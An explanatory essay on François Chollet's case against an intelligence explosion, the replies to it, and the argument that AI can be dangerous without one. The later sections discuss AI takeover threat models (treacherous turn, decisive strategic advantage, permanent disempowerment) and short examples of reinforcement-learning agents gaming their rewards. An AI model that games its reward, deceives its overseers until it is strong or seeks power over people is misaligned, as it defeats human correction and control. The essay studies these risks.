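# Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion, and the reply that AI can be dangerous without one

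## Chollet's case: intelligence depends on its situation and cannot explode

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, each step faster or larger than the last, until they far exceed human ability. In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that this could not happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the subject since the 1990s, answered the essay almost line by line, and the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak also responded. The disagreement continues. *The window for action may close* (Stan, September 2026) reported a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

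### Good's argument and the fear that came with it

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking and later on early computers. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from a paragraph that Good published in 1965. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

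The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis. It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each round instead brought half the gain of the round before, the gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on would never add up to more than 2. Progress would stall even though every machine improved on its maker. Much of the later dispute is about which of these patterns AI would follow.

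Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for the hypothetical first system good enough at AI design to start recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses its abilities to raise those same abilities or to build a more able successor. Yampolskiy (2015) writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that the ambition to write self-improving software is as old as computer science. "Foom", which Der Spiegel (2026) traces to 2008, is the informal name for an intelligence explosion so fast (days to months) that people have no time to respond. By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred the broader term "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimization, whether or not it improves itself.

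The idea of an intelligence explosion raised fears of losing control from the start. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. But in 1965 Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and called it the last invention people would ever need to make.

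Later writers warned that a self-improving AI might become too powerful for anyone to stop it from achieving its goals, and that those goals might differ from ours. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that this combination could be disastrous. In their version, the machine only has to be very good at reaching its goals; it does not have to be conscious or hostile. The control problem is how to keep AI systems that are more capable than people doing what people intend, and correctable when they don't. An explosion would make that problem much harder, because people might discover a mistake in the system's goals only after it had become too powerful to correct.

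### Chollet and his target

Chollet created Keras, a widely used open-source library for building neural networks, and released it in 2015. He later devised ARC-AGI, a test of how AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems (Fast Company Middle East, *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*). *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents him as a critic of the industry's heavy reliance on large language models.

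The quotations here from Chollet's 2017 essay come from Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which quotes the essay passage by passage. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the reply. Chollet restated his case in a 2019 interview, *François Chollet*, on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

Chollet argues against the seed AI story, in which a system slightly better than people at general problem-solving starts designing its successors and soon surpasses humans by orders of magnitude. He thinks the story rests on a mistaken picture of intelligence. He told Fridman that the story's proponents treat intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, like the height of a building. In his view, intelligence arises from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, and the word loses its meaning without any one of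 them.

### A mind fits its situation

Chollet's opening argument uses the no free lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than any other, including random guessing, when averaged over all possible problems. A method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. For example, suppose a program guesses the third of three coin flips from the first two. There are eight possible sequences, and each opening pair is followed by heads in one and tails in another, so whatever rule the program follows, it will be right on exactly four of the eight.

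Chollet concludes from this that there is no such thing as general intelligence. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, he argues, it makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. (Aaronson and Yudkowsky reject this use of the theorem.) He adds that the minds and machines we know are specialized. The AI systems of 2017 played Go or sorted images into fixed categories. An octopus has an intelligence "specialized in the problem of being an octopus", and a human has one specialized in being human.

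Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and asks whether it would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. A human brain has built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes in a head that turns, and Chollet holds that it needs these expectations to begin controlling a body.

In the interview he put the point less absolutely. He said that every intelligent system has some generality, but only within a category of problems. People, for instance, have little working memory and are bad at planning years ahead. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into programs that generalize, meaning programs that work in situations it has not yet met. By that definition, one system can be more intelligent than another, provided the comparison controls for prior knowledge and amount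 of experience.

Chollet argues that a human mind needs an upbringing as well as a body. His example is feral children, who grow up outside human society. He writes that they become in effect animals and can no longer acquire language or human behaviour once they return, though he concedes that the evidence is scarce. He concludes that nobody can raise an agent's intelligence indefinitely by tuning its brain, any more than a factory can raise its output by speeding up the conveyor belt. In his view, the mind, the senses and the surroundings have to develop together.

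Chollet argues that if problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that everyone else had given up on and would end up ruling the world, as some people fear superhuman AI will. In practice, they mostly lead ordinary lives. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, with no writing and a language of a few thousand words, would have achieved little that we would recognise as genius. By the same reasoning, Chollet expects that a superhuman artificial brain in a human body in today's world would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

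In the interview, Chollet said that many people alive today may be as gifted as Einstein but remain in the "patent clerk days", because Einstein's achievement took a genius meeting a big problem at the right time. Without the problem, he argued, there is only potential intelligence. Boaz Barak rejected the essay's title but granted that the individuals who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone. He cites William James Sidis, a celebrated child prodigy who had little influence as an adult.

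This argument concerns what intelligence can achieve in the world and leaves open whether a machine could make itself more intelligent. But Good's story requires the machine to gain both intelligence and power over its surroundings, since greater intelligence alone would be no great threat.

### Civilization as the designer

Chollet credits human progress to civilization, because single brains achieve so little. He thinks most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, institutions and other people. Civilization solves problems far beyond any individual's ability, and in the interview Chollet described science as a kind of superhuman problem-solving system that already exists.

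Chollet applies this to the making of AI. He argues that no individual human can design an intelligence greater than their own, but that billions of brains, accumulating knowledge over thousands of years, may eventually produce artificial brains that exceed a single person's. He then asks whether those AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, and answers, "No, no more than any of us can." They would contribute to civilization, which would use them to build the next generation of AI much as it has used earlier tools. He says human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", meaning that they were not the main limit on its pace, so better brains would not speed it up much.

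Others had made related points before him. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall observed that even if people can eventually build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can build its own equal, it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit. Chollet goes further and asserts that the conclusion is false. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a catalogue of objections, includes one from the physicist David Deutsch, who saw no reason to expect AI to be different when billions of humans already exist.

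Chollet's argument allows for superhuman AI, which he expects to come slowly and collectively. He told Fridman that he saw no reason why people would not eventually build machines with human-level intelligence, though he did not think they were close.

### Feedback loops that level off

In his last argument, Chollet concedes that recursive self-improvement is real and common. Better manufacturing robots help to make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has greater military means to expand, and an investor with more money can make more. Since none of these has exploded, Chollet infers that a self-improving AI would not explode either.

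He gives two mechanisms. One is the bottleneck, where improving one part of a system makes another part the limit. The other is the counter-reaction, a process that arises in response to the growth and works against it. In the interview he described a device that measures its own acceleration and uses its engine to accelerate further in proportion. It would not reach infinite speed, because air resistance would limit it. Without air, another limit would take over, ultimately perhaps the speed of light.

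Chollet regards science as the closest thing we have to a self-improving superhuman AI, so its record is his main evidence. Scientific discoveries lead to computers and instruments that speed up later discoveries, yet he holds that scientific progress is "measurably linear". In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, mathematics moves no faster than it did in 1920, and medicine has improved at a steady rate for decades. He told Fridman that people who see exponential progress are counting papers and patents, which measure the resources that go into science. To measure output, he cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years. Chollet said that the ratings, plotted over time, gave a flat line in every discipline.

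His explanation is that discoveries get harder as a field matures. The founders of information theory made the easier discoveries, and their successors needed more people to get smaller results. Researchers must learn more before they can contribute, spend more time keeping up with one another, and pay for more expensive experiments because others have already run the cheap ones. Chollet also suspects that funding adjusts itself, because when investment and progress fall, easier discoveries remain until someone makes them.

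Chollet offered no formula for this, but a simple one fits. Let progress P depend on the logarithm of the resources R available to science, so that P = c log R. If resources grow exponentially, as R = R₀e^(gt), then P = c log R₀ + cgt, which is a straight line in time. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky applies the same assumption to an AI that reinvests its own output. An amount of work w brings a return of log(w), reinvesting that brings log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting from w = 1,000 and using natural logarithms, the first return is about 6.908, the second is about 6.915, and later returns barely increase. Under this assumption, an AI can improve itself, but doing so adds very little.

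How strongly the history of science supports Chollet's case depends on how progress is measured. Expert ratings of significance are judgements, and a discovery rated no higher than one from 1900 may still give people far more power over the world. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's description for recent history, while Barak thinks scientific progress has been accelerating.

### Impossible, or only slower

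Chollet claims in his title that an explosion is impossible, but much of his evidence supports a weaker claim, that surroundings and bottlenecks would slow one down. Yudkowsky had earlier used nuclear physics to distinguish such claims. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1, but its speed also depends on how quickly the neutrons emerge. The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes, because it depended on neutrons that emerge with a delay. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

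For AI, the strong claim is that k must stay below 1, so that each round of improvement leads to a smaller one. The weaker claim requires only long delays or a k not much above 1.

Two of Chollet's arguments are meant to support the strong claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. The first uses the no free lunch theorem, the only proof in his case. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence, the seed AI that Good's successors imagined could not exist. The second is his assertion that no mind can design a greater one. This would also rule out an explosion, but his evidence is the record of individual humans, who have never been able to rewrite their own minds as a machine could. His argument that intelligence needs a body and an upbringing is harder to place because its strength depends on how it is read. If it is a definition of intelligence, it means that a brain cannot grow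 more intelligent on its own. As an observation about children, it shows only that learning takes some experience, not how much a machine would need or how quickly it could get it.

Bottlenecks and the record of science support the weaker claim. They show that feedback loops often level off, but not how far one might rise first. Chollet writes in his summary that self-improving systems tend to follow linear or "sigmoidal" paths, and a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises steeply before it flattens. Two years later he told Fridman that anyone can "absolutely accelerate any problem solving process", and that explosive growth on a single kind of task was probably possible to some extent. He said his case was "not like a mathematical proof of anything" and that he wanted to question a dominant narrative.

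Even a slowed process can be fast. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes an intermediate scenario, the "intelligence combustion", in which the whole economy improves AI and no single system gets far ahead. This is close to Chollet's own account of what drives improvement. Yet the economist Robin Hanson predicted that the economy in such a world would double every month to every year.

The essay argues against an intelligence explosion, but ruling one out would not by itself show that AI is safe. An explosion is one route to machines that people cannot control, and AI systems might also overtake people gradually, one ability after another. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* distinguishes this possibility from an explosion. Chollet expects civilization to build superhuman AI, and none of his five arguments shows that people could control it. He himself warned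 in the 2019 interview of mass surveillance and of recommendation algorithms that could steer the beliefs of whole populations, and said that people were handing more and more decisions to algorithms with very little supervision.

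## The replies: what Chollet's arguments do and do not show

In his December 2017 reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky took Chollet's arguments one at a time and asked whether each supports its conclusion, on the principle that an argument can be bad even if its conclusion is true. He did not try to prove that an intelligence explosion will happen. Most of Chollet's arguments fail to show that one is impossible. The argument from bottlenecks is stronger, and the philosopher David Thorstad later built a more careful case on it.

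### No free lunch in a world with patterns

The no free lunch theorem counts every possible problem equally. Yudkowsky used coin flips to show how much depends on that. Suppose a coin may be biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, a formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips this is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about two-thirds.

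An "even-odds" method, by contrast, treats every sequence of flips as equally likely, so it always puts the probability of heads at one-half, even after a thousand heads in a row. No method, including Laplace's rule, can beat it on a fair coin. But on a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, Laplace's rule gets close to 0.73 within a couple of hundred flips, and it would adjust just as well to a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time.

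Laplace's rule does slightly worse than the even-odds method on fair coins. It gives a particular sequence of 100 flips with 50 heads a probability about eight times lower than the even-odds method does. For a particular sequence with 73 heads, the probability is about 6,500 times higher. Averaged over all 2^100 possible sequences, the two methods assign the same probability, so the no-free-lunch theorem still holds. But some sequences occur more often than others in the real world. For example, a coin that has landed heads a million times will probably land heads again.

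Some methods are therefore more general than others in the world we live in. Laplace's rule works for any coin with a fixed bias, while a rule that always predicts a 0.73 chance of heads works only for a coin with that bias. A person can also spot the pattern in HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. Yudkowsky considers Solomonoff induction more general than all of these. It is an ideal method that favours sequences a short program could generate, but it is far too demanding to run. He considers people more general than octopuses in the same sense, since people have walked on the Moon.

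In *Quickies*, a blog post from the same month, Aaronson called the theorem trivial because it only rules out beating brute-force search on random problems. He found some valuable criticism in Chollet's essay but nothing close to what computer scientists require before they call something impossible. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side.

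Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) revive the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, citing the same theorem and holding that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They think people feel general only because they cannot perceive their blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, can be beaten by a program running on an ordinary computer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning competence in every possible environment. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that he accepted that the theorem constrains any finite system but still called brains "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with limited time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction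 of possible problems.

Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right, their argument does little to support Chollet's. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and a specialized machine could be. They also want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which presumably includes AI research.

### Chollet's later definition

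Two years after the essay, Chollet published *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which contains a fuller version of the definition he gave Fridman, that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure also accounts for how much the tasks differ from what the system has already encountered. Chollet treats generality as a spectrum. He notes that the no free lunch theorem assumes problems are uniformly distributed, which they are not in our universe, and he sees no reason in principle why human efficiency should be the upper limit.

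That concession covers most of what Yudkowsky used the coin example to argue. The essay's claim that general intelligence does not exist is true only in the sense that no system is good at everything, which Yudkowsky had already granted.

The definition gives Chollet a new argument. In a later post, he described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum. Raising it is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvement is marginal. Towell quotes this post and mostly rejects it in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. The coins also illustrate Chollet's point. If a coin lands on one side 73 percent of the time, nobody can call it correctly more often than that in the long run, so a predictor that knows the bias cannot improve. But Laplace's rule is nearly optimal for that coin and very poor at predicting a repeating HTT sequence, and nobody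 knows whether human AI researchers are similarly close to the optimum or far from it. Even a machine that only matched human efficiency could also think faster and run in many copies.

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles put the definition into practice, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this may tie the concept too closely to one kind of puzzle. An AI might do badly on such puzzles and still be very good at designing AI.

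### Gifted people, chimpanzees and Go

Chollet inferred from the ordinary lives of most very gifted people that a superhuman brain would not achieve much more than a smart person does. Aaronson replied by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Yudkowsky thought the comparison too narrow, because all human brains share one design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities are therefore either shared by the whole species or almost absent from it, and even Einstein's brain had roughly the same design as everyone else's. A machine, by contrast, could have a brain a hundred times larger, or one that ran a million times faster.

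He asked why the same reasoning would not apply to chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but that does not show that humans will never reach the Moon. Chollet could answer that civilization reached the Moon, and that a human raised in the jungle would get no further than a chimpanzee. That is partly right, but a chimpanzee raised in a human household does not become an engineer, so some of the difference must be in the brain.

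Yudkowsky's other example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Unlike the earlier AlphaGo, which started from a large store of human games, it started from scratch, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no person could have reinvented it alone and then beaten the masters. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning.

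He gave a similar answer to Chollet's argument about feral children. Children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure to encode in the genes what their surroundings reliably supplied. Their need for an upbringing shows that a mind requires some experience, but not that a machine would need decades of it, when three days might be enough.

But Go is an unusually favourable case because it has exact rules and a clear score, and a computer can generate as many practice games as the program needs. Research generally lacks these advantages. Experiments take time, and people may disagree for years about whether a result matters. Chollet similarly argued in 2019 that skill gained from unlimited data is no evidence of generality, and that AlphaGo had found no use outside board games. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general rule that human achievement marks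 the limit of what a single system can do, but it does not show how far self-play would work in research. Go is a closer comparison for the parts of AI research that have a clear score, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text.

Chollet's claim that no AI could develop AI greater than itself has the same weakness. He supports it by observing that billions of people have lived and none of them has designed an intelligence alone. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong thread, objected that the same argument could be made against solving any unsolved problem. Yudkowsky cited the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated through an online forum with the help of four chess masters. He took the game as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech carries so little information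 between them.

Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess, so the game is weak evidence about what a mind could do without civilization. Boaz Barak noted that a simulated population of average humans, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up scientific discovery. This is a difficulty for Chollet even if he is right that civilization designs AI, because AI systems that can do researchers' work make civilization bigger.

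### Linear science and an exponential economy

Chollet wrote in his essay that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor at each step. Yudkowsky answered that world GDP is an obvious counterexample. He argued that the economy has grown exponentially for a long time, so its necessary inputs must have kept up or people must have found substitutes for them. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has looked linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single unified agent to have that problem. His reply gave no evidence for this explanation.

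Barak disagreed with Chollet about science, arguing that it has been accelerating because scientists use its results to get further results. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and computer simulations help physicists. Barak described this mechanism but gave no measurements. Chollet accepts the mechanism but thinks rising difficulty cancels it out.

Chollet gave his reasons five years earlier in an essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, and each chose the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that they could make with their limited effort. On average the first researcher made an impact of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, so exponentially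 growing resources yield only linear progress. He then gave a self-improving AI the same shrinking supply of discoveries and found that its rate of progress fell towards zero.

The three figures fit his conclusion poorly. An exponential decline would remove the same share each time, but the first drop is 61 percent and the second 21 percent. The model also assumes that the remaining discoveries shrink by a constant factor, which makes their total value finite, so the AI must stagnate. Chollet acknowledged that the AI might grow exponentially at the start if there were many big discoveries to make, and said that someone would have to test the model against data.

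Suppose a system's capability, X, grows at the rate cX^p, where p describes how strongly capability feeds back into further progress and c sets the overall pace. If X starts at 1 and c = 0.1, the results for different values of p are as follows.

| p | Type of growth | X at time 9 | X at time 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| 1 | Exponential | about 2.5 | about 2.7 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 10 | 100 |

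With p = 2, X becomes infinite at time 10. No real system can do that, so some limit must stop the growth first. World GDP is evidence that p can be about 1 over long periods, which refutes the claim that growth is always linear. It does not establish an intelligence explosion, which most models represent with a p above 1.

GDP also doesn't measure the scientific progress Chollet had in mind. An economy can grow exponentially with more people, machines and energy while scientific understanding advances steadily, so both descriptions may be true. Chollet's related complaint that computers have become only slightly more useful since 1992 is similarly ambiguous because, as the LessWrong commenter pointed out, people tend to perceive exponential improvements as linear.

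### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

The same commenter thought the passage on bottlenecks was the only valid argument in Chollet's essay, and that Robin Hanson had already made it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, develops this argument without the rest of Chollet's case. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, and he does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. He argues that the claim of sustained rapid growth over several orders of magnitude is extraordinary, and that its defenders have not produced the evidence it needs.

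Exponential growth can be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Growth that is faster than exponential may not last. In a well-known model from 1960, the world's population became infinite in 2026, but actual growth slowed, and the United Nations later projected a plateau of around 11 billion.

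Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the difficulty of a problem does not depend on who works on it.

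Thorstad uses this evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who modelled the growth of intelligence as research effort divided by the difficulty of further gains. Bostrom supposed that effort rises in proportion to intelligence and that difficulty falls at the same rate, which makes p equal to 2. Thorstad replies that the history of hardware suggests further gains get harder.

The eighteen-fold fall is weaker evidence than it looks. It concerns the effort needed for each doubling, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the last. If research effort rose in proportion to the number of transistors, and that number doubled every two years, an eighteen-fold fall over 43 years would lower p only from 2 to about 1.8. Thorstad's case therefore depends mainly on the further claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty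 years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites findings that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go programs are rated in Elo points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. There is no agreed unit for the ability to design better AI, which is the ability that matters for an intelligence explosion.

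Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks does not need such a unit. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In AI development, the slow part might be building chip factories or generating electricity.

Yudkowsky had answered the general point in 2017. He argued that capable agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy still grows exponentially and did not run out of wheat in 1200. He also rejected Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. He guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new experiments in physics or biology, progress might speed up 50 times, with the rest of the gain lost to waiting for computers. There is now some evidence against Chollet's claim as well. *Confronting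 the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently rose about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance.

Yudkowsky's guess and Thorstad's example use the same arithmetic. Yudkowsky's 50-fold gain from researchers who are 1,000 times faster implies that about 2 percent of the original work cannot speed up at all. In Thorstad's example, the figure is 10 percent. Neither figure was measured. Capable agents might shrink the slow part by designing experiments that need less computing power, but a chip factory still takes time to build.

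A 50-fold speed-up would not by itself be an explosion, because it multiplies c in the growth equation and leaves p unchanged. But even with linear growth, raising c from 0.1 to 5 would take X from 1 to 46 by time 9, instead of to 1.9.

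## The case that AI can be dangerous without an explosion

Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI only begins to make this case. He called recursive self-improvement "only one input" to capability gain and noted that Go programs had recently become much stronger without it. He also accepted that growth has limits, since no mind can expand faster than light or use more atoms than there are, but he thought "bounded, therefore harmless" was a fallacy. He gave the example of a supernova, which has a finite temperature but would still overwhelm a fireproof suit.

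Yudkowsky also noted briefly that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and he thought a similar gap between people and unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from ours) was a matter of "legitimate concern", whatever it is called. To illustrate such gaps, he imagined showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517, who could not tell that it would cool a house because nobody then knew how pressure and temperature are related. People overseeing a far more capable AI might have the same trouble judging its plans. But he did not explain in the reply how an AI would come to have the wrong goals, or why people would fail to correct it in time.

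### Four premises, one of them about speed

Other authors supply those steps. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can come to exceed people at most of the tasks that matter.
2. Their goals may differ from the ones their developers intended, in ways that are hard to detect.
3. People come to rely on them.
4. Their abilities grow faster than people find and fix their faults.

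If all four hold, people may end up depending on systems that they can no longer correct.

MIRI's later essay *The Problem* defends the first premise by arguing that nothing makes progress stop at the human level. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this argument separately from the intelligence explosion hypothesis. They note that it requires only skill at the tasks that bring power, not a single quantity called general intelligence, so Chollet's doubts about general intelligence do not affect it. The individual systems also need not be brilliant, because software is easy to copy and a very large number of capable systems could hold great power if they cooperated.

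Two reinforcement learning systems provide small examples of the second premise. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for its results without telling it how to get them, and the reward may not capture what they want. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect points and never won the race. Even a well-chosen reward can fail if the training situations are too limited. Researchers trained another system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields for protection. This looked like good play while monsters were around, but the system kept collecting shields in places without monsters, where they were useless. Neither system was dangerous, and the examples don't show how often more careful testing would miss such faults.

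On the third premise, Bales and colleagues think people might voluntarily give power to AI systems because capable systems are useful. Armies, for example, might let AI control their drones. Competition between companies and between governments would discourage anyone from waiting until the systems were safe.

Only the fourth premise concerns speed, and it requires fast progress rather than a jump. If, for example, ability doubled every 4 months and engineers needed 12 months to find and fix a fault, ability would double three times before they finished. The newest systems would then be eight times as capable as those in which the fault first appeared. If ability doubled every 4 years instead, the newest systems would be only about 19 percent more capable. In general, ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during a repair, where T is the repair time and D is the doubling time.

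The growth in this example never accelerates beyond an ordinary exponential, so it is not an explosion. It is dangerous because D is short compared with T. Chollet's bottlenecks could therefore rule out an explosion and still leave the fourth premise true. But the premise fails if people can shorten the repairs. If AI tools cut the repair time to 4 months, only one doubling would occur during a repair. Developers could also hold back new systems until they had fixed the old ones, which is why the argument depends on competition.

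In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung draws a stronger conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Dung uses the speed of recent progress only to argue that people could build AI capable of this by then. Other premises are that incentives will lead someone to build it and that giving AI the right goals appears to be a hard technical problem.

### Fast progress and sudden progress

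Continuous progress is progress without a sudden jump above the earlier trend, and it can still be fast if the growth curve is steep. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, which discusses the exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky, defines a discontinuity as a switch to a new pattern of growth, which would appear as a sudden step in what AI can do or in how quickly it improves.

Guns improved continuously, from early models that were worse than crossbows to the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly, because a chain reaction does not start until many separate breakthroughs are in place. Most technologies are more like guns, so expecting a jump in AI requires a specific reason. But self-improvement could also build up continuously, since AI that speeds up research a little will probably come before AI that speeds it up a lot. Progress would then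 accelerate earlier, and even without a jump, very capable AI would arrive sooner than if the acceleration began only at the human level.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to measure takeoff, the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from little to overwhelming. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he defined takeoff as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

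The world economy has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would mean four years of growth at roughly six times the usual rate. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" for one that lasts months or years, and "fast" for one that lasts minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would therefore be moderate for Bostrom.

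Christiano's definition measures economic growth, which may be a poor guide to progress in AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI part may grow steadily for years while it is too small to affect the total, then cause world output to rise steeply once the AI part is large. Steady technical progress would then count as a fast takeoff, and anyone watching economic growth for a warning would get it late.

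The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the side of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one next to it, but nobody would want to ski down. The post discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. People had been calling that kind of forecast a slow takeoff.

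### Which older claims needed a jump

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) examined how the case for worrying about AI had changed since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Three of Bostrom's claims relied on a sudden jump in AI capability: that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others; that people could not solve the control problem by trial and error; and that an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to turn against people, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

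A jump would support each claim by putting one system far ahead of its nearest rival, leaving people without experience of anything nearly as capable, and skipping the stage at which weaker systems try to deceive people and get caught. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace had argued, without assuming a jump, that people could still lose control of the future to misaligned AI. Their argument depends on the gap between AI and people, so it doesn't require the best AI to be far ahead of the second best. Adamczewski found these newer arguments less detailed than the old ones.

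In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show that the claim about a single leader still holds. He assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the leading country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be 3 years to about 4 months.

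Kokotajlo thought an AI company could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. Spies might not prevent this, since the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. Other projects might share research in a coalition against the leader, but he expected this to be harder than organising a trade embargo. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world if it chose to.

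He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, writing, "My original argument was wrong". He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. As an invented example, suppose a company is 300 ideas ahead and its rivals find 100 ideas a year, so they need three years to catch up. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster and the company is still 300 ideas ahead, the rivals need less than four months. A company that makes only a small share of the world's discoveries would therefore struggle to stay three years ahead as progress speeds up.

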